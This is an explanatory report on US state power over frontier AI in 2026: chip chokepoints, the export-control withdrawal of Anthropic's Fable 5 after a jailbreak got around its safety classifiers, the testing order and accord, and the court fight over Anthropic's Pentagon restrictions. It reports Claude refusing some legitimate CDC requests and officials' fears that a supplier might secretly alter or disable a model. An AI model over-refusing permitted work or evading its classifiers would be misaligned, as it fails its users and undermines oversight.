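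When chips need the same parts, one customer's order can delay another's. A US rule of January 2026 allows case-by-case exports to China of Nvidia's H200, an older chip that uses the same memory as the newer B200. IFP, a US think tank, estimates that every 100,000 H200s for China could delay about 75,000 B200s if memory makers could not raise output at all. That assumption is extreme, but competition for memory is why an export license can matter to American developers as well as Chinese ones.

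Suppliers depend on their customers too. Nvidia's five largest customers, the hyperscalers, accounted for slightly over half of its data-centre revenue in the quarter ending in January 2026. These customers are also designing their own chips to reduce their reliance on Nvidia.

Governments can close this chain at several points, and the effects would reach a developer at very different speeds:

| What a state could cut off | Which states could do it | When a developer would feel it |
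|---|---|---|
| Rented computing | The United States, through its cloud companies; the country where the data centre stands | The same day |
| Deliveries of new chips | The United States, through export controls | Within months, as rivals expand |
| Chip manufacturing | Taiwan, by order; China, by blockade or attack | Within months, as stocks run out |
| Machines for chip factories | The United States and its allies | Over several years |

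A developer that received no more chips could keep running the ones it had, but it would soon fall behind. The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025. At that pace, a developer that began with 12% of the total and added none would have 4% a year later. Export controls on chipmaking equipment take effect more slowly because they limit how many chips a country can make in future. According to IFP, such controls, imposed by the United States and its allies, are the reason Huawei and other Chinese companies cannot produce AI chips at scale.

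The United States has authority over more of these points than any other state, since the hyperscalers, Nvidia and most frontier developers are American. Taiwan's chip factories are the exception. Bloomberg Law's *US Imports More From Taiwan Than China for First Time in Decades* (2026) reported that US imports from Taiwan reached $24.7 billion in December 2025 and exceeded those from China, largely because of chips and servers for AI. But China is 2.7 times as exposed to a disruption of chip supplies as the United States, according to Epoch AI's model. A war over Taiwan would stop deliveries to both countries, and neither Washington nor the companies could replace the lost factories for years.

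## Can the US government stop a company from releasing a model?

The US government can stop a release in practice, at least for a few weeks and when the company chooses to comply. In June 2026 the Commerce Department stopped two of Anthropic's models within hours by sending the company a letter, whereas cutting off a developer's supply of new chips would take months to have an effect. It is much less certain that the government can lawfully stop a release, because no court has ruled on the letter and Congress has not decided who may hold a model back.

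### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 is better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, so Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defending important systems against hackers. It released Fable 5 to everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Fable 5's main protection as a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch a conversation and block requests that look like hacking. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests too, because that makes them harder to evade. According to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had helped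 test Fable and approved its release.

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and rents it computers, then found a jailbreak, a way around some of Fable's safeguards. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026), drawing on American newspapers, reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, alerted US officials. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and told him that the National Security Agency (NSA) had verified the problem. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) notes that Amodei resisted requests to take Fable off the market voluntarily.

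The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived on June 12, and from then on Anthropic needed a license to give any foreign national access to either model. The rule applied to people abroad, to foreigners in the United States without permanent residence, and to Anthropic's own foreign staff. It did not bar Americans, but they lost access too because the company could not check nationality. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials knew this would happen and used an export rule to take Fable away from Americans as well.

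Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day after that. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei stayed out of the talks with the Commerce Department, which helped reduce friction, while co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick.

On June 26 Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. He kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On June 30 he withdrew the license requirement for both Mythos 5 and Fable, and Fable returned the next day.

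By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's method in more than 99% of cases, though it also interrupts ordinary programming work more often. The company had promised Lutnick that it would look for security risks and deal with them, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for these and future models. In its public announcement, it also promised early access to new models and their safeguards, staff to help government testers, and computing power for government research.

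Some of Anthropic's commitments were smaller concessions than they looked, because Anthropic and OpenAI already had agreements to give the National Institute of Standards and Technology access to major models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Lutnick's freedom to reimpose the license requirement may matter more than any of the commitments. In his June 30 letter, quoted by Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman for Reuters, he reserved the right to do so if Anthropic broke its commitments or simply "should circumstances change".

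### Why the government acted

In his first letter, Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises a fuller account from David Sacks, the White House's AI czar until March. According to Sacks, a partner that both sides trusted had shown that the jailbreak could make Fable work as a cyber weapon. He said Anthropic would neither fix the problem nor withdraw the model, so the government used export controls as a last resort.

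Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. It repeated Amazon's demonstration on other models and found that several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, identified the same software flaws. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had much to gain from the result. But if its findings are right, Amazon's demonstration cannot by itself explain why Fable had to be withdrawn while GPT-5.5 stayed on the market.

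Officials may have worried about a better jailbreak. Because Fable and Mythos are one model, such a jailbreak could give any customer the abilities that Anthropic had reserved for vetted partners. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that no tester had yet found a method that opened up a wide range of those abilities, but that someone probably would eventually.

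Other observers suspected that the order was revenge. The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order as proof that he had been right. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities. However, Amazon had little reason to exaggerate the danger, since doing so would hurt a company it had invested in. Within two weeks, the White House also asked OpenAI to hold back its next model. The quarrel may help explain why Anthropic received an order backed by criminal penalties while OpenAI received only a request, but Anthropic had already refused a request.

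### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells one company that it now needs a license for a particular export. The letter takes effect at once, without the public consultation that a new regulation normally needs. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has regularly sent such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The department had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

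Lutnick cited two legal powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation allows the department to require a license when a product might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Neither power is a very strong justification for cutting off a Canadian programmer's access to Fable.

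The larger difficulty is that a company might not be exporting anything when it answers a foreigner's question. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country only if the company "releases" the technology. A Fable user types a request and receives an answer without seeing the weights or the source code. In 2016 the department explained that potential access to a technology is not a release.

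The Commerce Department had also told companies three times, in 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using software over the internet is not an export. Those opinions were still on its website in June, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In January the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use. The bill suggests that the department did not already have this power.

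The government could reply that giving a rival access to a model amounts to releasing it, because the rival can then distil the model. The Harvard essay casts doubt on this because the regulations treat ordinary software differently. Giving a foreigner in the United States the version of a program that runs on a computer does not count as an export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

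Rozenshtein thinks the government could better argue that some of the model's answers are controlled technology. Instructions for a cyberattack might count, whoever or whatever wrote them. But this would justify only blocking dangerous answers, which Anthropic's filters were already supposed to do. To ban all foreign use, the government would have to show that the filters were inadequate, which Anthropic denied. A control on the weights would have a firmer legal basis, but the weights never leave Anthropic's servers, so it would mainly shut out the company's foreign researchers, including some who might be needed to fix the flaw.

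No judge ruled on the order. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued the government on June 23 but dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Anthropic objected publicly but complied. It had recently filed for a stock market listing, and Bove notes that open hostility with the administration could have hindered the listing. A company in that position may prefer a quick settlement even when it has a strong legal case, so an order of doubtful legality can be almost as effective as a lawful one.

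### Executive Order 14409

Ten days before Lutnick's letter, President Trump signed an order for a much gentler procedure. The order, *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set it up.

The agencies first develop classified benchmarks that test a model's ability to attack and defend computer systems. The director of the NSA uses the results to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". A developer may request this decision while still working on the model. If the model qualifies, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. This early release is meant to let a bank or an electricity company, for instance, use the model to find and repair flaws in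 its own systems before attackers have anything as good.

A developer that wanted its partners to have a model on October 1 would therefore give government testers access around September 1. Early access has no time limit, so the developer could release the model to the public on October 2 or never. The order also doesn't specify what happens if the testers find a serious danger on the last day. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) concludes that a developer could apparently go ahead anyway, knowing that it might face legal and financial retaliation.

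The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. It provides no new funding, and the Brennan Center doubts that the agencies have enough expertise left. CISA has lost a third of its staff under the second Trump administration.

### GPT-5.6, the secret framework and the White House Accord

OpenAI had GPT-5.6 ready before the agencies finished the procedure. Two White House offices asked the company to release it first to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that this was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed and released the model on June 26 to a limited group. Bloomberg had put the number of partners at 20. Quartz (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees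 the government was approving access customer by customer.

OpenAI called its decision voluntary but wrote that this kind of process should not become the "long-term default", as quoted in *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*. The administration agreed to a broad launch about two weeks later. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that OpenAI had surely noticed what happened to Anthropic when it refused.

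The White House announced on August 3 that the framework was complete and showed it to several large developers the next day. Fortune (2026) reported that those developers agreed to it, but the public and most of the industry could not read it. The Next Web notes that the benchmarks and the threshold for a covered model are classified. The White House withheld the framework itself even though it is not classified. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered and whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

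People briefed on the White House meetings leaked some of the framework's contents to Axios. They said a covered model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but that "state-of-the-art" is not clearly defined. That leaves out open-weight models, which are the hardest to deal with after release. A Chinese developer could publish a model as capable as Fable with weaker safeguards, and American users could download it without any review.

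In September the White House moved from testing models to checking the companies that build them. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, describes the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that developers and the president signed on September 29. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have until December 31 to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, so the auditors may start work a month before they have standards to audit against.

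### Does this amount to licensing?

Under an ordinary licensing system, a company needs permission before it sells a product, knows what standard the product has to meet, and can appeal if the agency refuses. In 2026, American developers needed something like permission to release a model, but they did not know what standard it had to meet and could not appeal a refusal.

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress makes the fullest case that this is licensing in practice. The administration sets the standards, helps choose who gets a model early, and has shown that it will punish a company that declines a request. It could abuse these powers in secret. Conner imagines officials giving the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election and denying it to the Democrats. Nobody has reported such a case, but the framework is unpublished, so outsiders would have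 trouble detecting one.

*What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reaches much the same conclusion. It calls the order a de facto involuntary licensing regime and objects that the administration does not seem to know what a company must do to get approval.

The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, reads the order more literally, as a voluntary system that stops short of licensing and could miss important models if developers stay out. That reading matches the text, but the text matters less once the government has shown how it may treat a developer that refuses. The claim that the system is really licensing would look wrong if a developer released a covered model against officials' wishes and faced no consequences.

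A court might still strike the arrangement down because no statute authorizes it, and the export rules are a poor substitute for one. The First Amendment is a further obstacle because American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, meaning a rule that stops people from saying or publishing something until an official allows it.

The closest precedent concerns Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student who wanted to share an encryption program and a paper about it. The State Department refused him an export license for both. As Lawfare recounts, a district court held that the paper and the program's source code were both speech, and that the restriction was an unconstitutional prior restraint. But people write and read source code, whereas a training algorithm produces a model's weights. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear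 whether weights are speech, and recommends that any licensing law include free-speech protections regardless.

A model's answers may have a stronger claim to First Amendment protection. The advocacy group TechFreedom argues that the answers are information, which Americans have a constitutional right to receive. Fable's users lost access to all its answers because some might be dangerous, so they would probably have had a better First Amendment case than Anthropic. Legion LegalTech had begun to make a similar argument before it dropped its suit.

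Congress could pass a law giving the government clear authority to stop a release, but the law could still be challenged on free speech grounds. In July Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order developers to slow or shut down frontier models after catastrophic incidents, according to TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026). Because the department could act only after a catastrophe, the bill would probably not have covered Fable, which had caused no known harm when Lutnick acted.

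### How companies shape the rules

The developers had already influenced the executive order before Trump signed it. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* reports that an earlier draft proposed 90 days of mandatory testing. Trump dropped that draft in May. According to the Brennan Center, Sacks played a large part in the delay and withdrew his opposition once the review had shrunk to 30 days. Tech Jacks Solutions relays unconfirmed reports that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg also lobbied the president directly, and that OpenAI and Anthropic wanted a review of only 14 days. If those reports are true, the companies got a voluntary system but not the 14-day review.

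Anthropic wrote on June 30 that it had worked closely with the government for ten weeks on the approach behind the order. It is also working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a scale of jailbreak severity. The scale would take into account how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to discover. By Anthropic's account, the June jailbreak was narrow and gave users nothing they could not get from other models, so it would score low on the first two criteria. Officials would have found it harder to justify the order if they had been using this scale in June.

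Such influence may be proper, since a government with depleted agencies needs the developers' help. But small developers did not get the same hearing, and Fortune reports that they were unhappy about a rulebook they could not read. Musk's 2024 election spending suggests that money may also buy access. The Brennan Center notes that some AI developers have donated large sums to Trump or to projects connected with him while lobbying for exemptions from regulation.

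In October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the draft would have let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and would not have required the outside evaluators who test models to be licensed. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. In June Amodei had argued that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessment found "unacceptable risks", which sounds like a much lower bar. The draft would have protected Anthropic from another letter like Lutnick's, but would also have made stopping a dangerous model in time harder.

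Anthropic's draft would also have overridden some state laws, but the company later called that wording imprecise and promised to rewrite it. Several states have passed binding rules, while Washington relies on voluntary ones. California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). They must report critical incidents within 72 hours or risk a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation, which is less than 0.2% of a covered company's annual revenue. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

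The federal government has sometimes taken a developer's side against a state. The law firm Pillsbury reports that the Justice Department intervened when xAI sued to overturn Colorado's law on discrimination by algorithms. Pillsbury also describes a bipartisan draft in Congress that would temporarily suspend certain state AI laws and create a federal system in their place.

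## Can a company refuse its own government the use of its model?

In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or for mass surveillance of Americans. No court ordered it to give in. The government then treated the refusal as a threat to national security, and two federal courts have reached opposite conclusions about whether the government could do so.

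### The demand for "all lawful uses"

The military began using Claude in 2024, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). (The court papers use "Department of War", the administration's name for the Defense Department.) The fullest account of what followed is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin issued on August 27. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon had always forbidden the two uses. The Pentagon still gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

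In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous killing and surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in emails that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended, and that existing surveillance law was not written for what AI makes possible. Better models could remove the objection about reliability, but the objection about the law is different because the company would be making up for what legislators have not done.

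In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in all its AI contracts. When he met Amodei on February 24, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said no company would hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin later pointed out that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second as essential to it.

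Anthropic refused in a public statement on February 26. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted his own order, which forbade any company that does business with the military to do any business with Anthropic.

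### Two designations under two statutes

On March 3, Hegseth formally signed two supply chain risk designations under different laws. Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts, as it explained in its appeal brief (Anthropic, 2026).

| | Section 3252 of Title 10, from 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
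| What they might do | Sabotage a system, add unwanted functions maliciously, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, add unwanted functions maliciously, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| What the supplier can lose | Work on national security systems | Contracts and subcontracts with the agency |
| The supplier's right to respond first | None in the statute, though the Constitution may require it | Yes, unless national security is urgently at stake |
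| Where the supplier can sue | Federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington |
| Result for Anthropic | Lin set the designation aside | The court upheld the designation, 2 to 1 |

When Congress passed the older law, it was worried about attacks on military networks and about suppliers introducing malicious code. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the risk as sabotage by foreign intelligence services, terrorists or "other hostile elements". Neither law mentions a supplier that openly insists on a contract term.

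### Why Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic

Lin suspended Trump's order, Hegseth's post and the section 3252 designation on March 26, and ruled them unlawful in August. The Pentagon's whole justification was a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who was also negotiating the contract. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has it, and the government offered nothing to rebut this. Government lawyers then argued that Anthropic might secretly poison a future version. They conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than other AI models whose workings are opaque.

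Lin held that section 3252 covers covert acts, not open bargaining over a contract. She also found that the Pentagon had broken its own rules. The risk assessment should have come from the under secretary for intelligence, but it came from Michael, who was responsible for research and engineering. Nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered milder measures.

For its free speech claim, Anthropic had to show that its statements were protected, that the government's response would deter an ordinary speaker, and that the statements were a substantial motive for the response. Much of the evidence of motive came from officials' own statements. In his memo, Michael listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown, and Hegseth attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric" in his post. On March 4, the day after the designation, Michael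 emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin thought the email was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage.

She also found that the government had violated due process by punishing Anthropic before hearing its side. At a hearing, Anthropic could have corrected the mistake about remote access. She rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had violated the separation of powers, and she left the Pentagon free to buy AI from someone else. The government did not defend Hegseth's ban on contractors' unrelated dealings with Anthropic, and its lawyers conceded that no statute allowed it.

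### Why the D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon

The designation under the 2018 law stayed in force throughout. On April 8, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend it. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the prospect of courts managing the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Foretek (2026) reported in *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* that the Pentagon reaffirmed the designation on June 3 and that Anthropic filed a second petition against that decision.

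Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the D.C. Circuit's September 25 opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. The opinion relies heavily on how Anthropic trains its models. The company builds restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority accepted that Anthropic acts "with noble intentions" but held that a person can "manipulate" a product under the 2018 law without any bad motive.

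Anthropic replied that it has no remote kill switch. The majority was not satisfied, because the company shapes Claude's behaviour in each new version and the Pentagon cannot keep using an old one forever. The judges also accepted that Hegseth had no milder option and could make a clean break instead of examining every possible use of Claude by every major contractor.

Anthropic's procedural arguments also failed. The Pentagon had claimed urgency to skip advance notice. It sent Anthropic its evidence on March 19, Anthropic answered, and Hegseth refused to change his mind. The majority concluded that an earlier hearing would have made no difference, so any error was harmless. It also held that the urgency allowed the Pentagon to exclude Anthropic first and hear from it afterward.

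On speech, the majority agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's campaigning for AI safety, but found that the campaigning had not caused the exclusion. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the passage. Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding, and the Pentagon had kept giving it work. The Pentagon excluded the company only when Anthropic rejected a term the Pentagon considered essential.

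Judge Karen Henderson dissented, having said at the May hearing that the designation looked like "a spectacular overreach" (Axios, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, 2026). She read "manipulate" in light of nearby words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", and concluded that it covers only deliberate and deceptive subversion. In her view, Congress did not mean to reach a contractor that honestly enforces restrictions the government dislikes. Because she found no authority for the designation, she did not need to decide whether it also violated the First Amendment. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026), Frazier similarly criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own statements pointed to a different kind of threat.

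Henderson's argument seems better. If any change a supplier makes to a product's behaviour is manipulation, every AI developer manipulates its models, because every developer trains them to refuse some requests. The Pentagon could then designate any of them. The majority replies that the law refers to "any person" and that Congress left the judgment about risk to the head of the agency. This is a serious textual point, but it leaves very little for a court to check.

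Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on October 13. It argues in its petition that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not announced a decision by November 20, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Forecasts about this case deserve some caution, since Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026) wrote on March 2 that the designation was political theatre and would not stick, but so far it has stuck.

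### Did the Pentagon punish speech or a refusal?

The difference between the two laws only partly explains the conflict between the courts. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of section 3252, which is narrower. But the courts also disagreed about why Hegseth acted, although both looked at the same few days in February.

Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had tolerated Anthropic's public advocacy for years, so the advocacy could not have been the cause. Lin wrote that it had tolerated the usage restrictions for two years, so the restrictions could not have been the cause. Each argument weakens the other. In February, Anthropic made its refusal final and public in a single statement, so the timing cannot show whether the final refusal or the publicity provoked the government.

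The scope of the punishment is better evidence of retaliation. A dispute over contract terms explains why the Pentagon would remove Claude from its own systems, but not why the Federal Housing Finance Agency should stop using it, or why a maker of aircraft parts should stop using it for payroll. Lin reviewed those wider measures, and retaliation is the most plausible explanation for them. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain, which Hegseth might have ordered even if Anthropic had refused in private. The two courts still conflict over the section 3252 designation, which had nearly the same practical effect as the designation the D.C. Circuit upheld.

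### Contract terms and trained restrictions

Anthropic had two ways to limit what the Pentagon did with Claude, and the courts focused on different ones. Lin mostly discussed the contract, whose limits she called purely contractual because Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing them. The company cannot see what the Pentagon asks Claude. Claude Gov, the version for national security users, records a risk score for each request, but Anthropic has no access to the scores and the monitoring cannot block anything.

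Katsas put more weight on training. Anthropic has trained Claude not to help make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. It also trains the model on a "constitution", a set of principles that includes respect for privacy and political freedom. These restrictions work without anyone at Anthropic monitoring its use. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, found that Claude was refusing some of its requests. The CDC was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

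Suppose an intelligence analyst asks Claude to search the phone records of a million Americans for signs of disloyalty. If the contract is the only safeguard, Claude may do the work and Anthropic will probably never find out. If Claude has been trained to refuse such searches, it may do so even when the contract doesn't mention surveillance. The contract lets Anthropic complain or end the relationship once it learns of a breach. Training can prevent the breach, but it is less precise and may also block a legitimate search that resembles a forbidden one.

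The Pentagon has protections against unwelcome training. It tests each new version before using it, and a model it has already installed does not change. A company therefore has little power over an installed model at first, but gains more as the model ages and the customer needs the next version. This is the sound part of the majority's argument. AI is improving so fast that a military that refused all updates would soon have an outdated system.

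But signing the clause Hegseth demanded on February 27 would not have solved this problem, because Anthropic could have agreed to "all lawful uses" and still trained Claude to refuse some of them. The government's lawyers admitted in writing to Lin that the risk of secret changes existed regardless of the Pentagon's contractual rights.

The courts also differed in how they interpreted an Anthropic executive's questions to a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny, press reports in the court record identify the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The D.C. Circuit described a dispute over whether Anthropic's contractual bans covered the operation, and said this dispute left the Pentagon unsure that Claude would perform as needed. Michael took the questioning as a sign that Anthropic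 might make its software stop working. Lin found that the record did not show what concerned the executive. She noted that nobody at Anthropic had tried to stop anything, and that Amodei had told the Pentagon the company did not object. Still, a commander who depends on a supplier's software has reason to worry when the supplier asks what it was used for.

### What the refusal achieved

Anthropic kept its two bans but lost the Pentagon as a customer, and it could not stop the Pentagon from seeking the same uses elsewhere. Hegseth had told Amodei that many other vendors had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. That agreement reportedly included a "safety layer". Amodei called it "safety theater" in a leaked memo to staff, though he was criticising a competitor that had just taken his customer. Some employees of OpenAI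 and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit.

The military also kept using Claude for a time after the break. Hegseth ordered Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months, and the department's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove the company's products. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, the day after Hegseth's post. Maven, a Palantir targeting system that reportedly ran Claude at the time, helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. The Next Web reported in June that Amodei did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in that strike, and that he said a human makes the final decision.

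Anthropic's restrictions would probably have permitted this use even if the Pentagon had accepted them. The company did not count a system that recommends targets to a human officer as lethal autonomous warfare, and Amodei had written in February that Anthropic had never objected to particular military operations. The two sides disagreed about far fewer uses than the public argument suggested.

The financial damage is hard to establish. Anthropic told Lin that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients by 50 to 100 percent, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. These are the company's own forecasts, made for a lawsuit. By late March, more than a hundred business customers had already contacted Anthropic with worries, and one partner with a multi-million-dollar contract had switched to a competitor's model for its work with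 the Food and Drug Administration.

The government responded by citing news reports from April and June that Anthropic's revenue was growing. Lin gave them little weight, because by then her injunction had suspended the measures in her case. But the designation under the 2018 law was in force during those months, and Anthropic grew anyway. That suggests it could survive losing the Pentagon's business, and that the real danger was Hegseth's ban on all dealings with defence contractors. The September ruling may bring back some of that danger, because cautious contractors might give up Claude even where no law requires it. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely.

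No public evidence shows how much military capability the Pentagon lost. Its contractors did have extra work, since trade associations told Lin that their members had to re-engineer products built with Claude. Other officials acted as though they still needed the company, even though the president had told every agency to stop using its technology. Senior White House staff met Amodei on April 17 to discuss working together on Mythos, and NASA, like the National Security Agency, was reportedly starting to use it.

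### Who should decide on military use

The democratic case for the Pentagon's position is that voters can remove a president and Congress can cut a budget, but neither can dismiss Amodei. Anthropic accepted part of this case when it said that the government, not private companies, makes military decisions. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but that a supplier of essential AI creates uncertainty for the military when it keeps control over lawful uses. Thayer works for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, and filed a brief supporting the government.

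The argument is most persuasive against a proposal that Michael says Anthropic made in December 2025. By his account, the Pentagon would have had to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its two bans. No elected government should have to call a supplier in the middle of an operation. A fixed ban that both sides know in advance is easier to defend, because the military can plan around it or buy something else.

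Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, told the D.C. Circuit that the government could simply not buy Claude if it did not meet the government's needs. This respects both officials' control over what the military does and companies' control over what they sell. The word "lawful" also resolves less of the dispute than it appears to, because the executive branch usually decides for itself what the law permits, and surveillance programmes are often secret. Congress could strengthen the Pentagon's position by writing rules for AI surveillance, since Anthropic would then have less reason to set its own.

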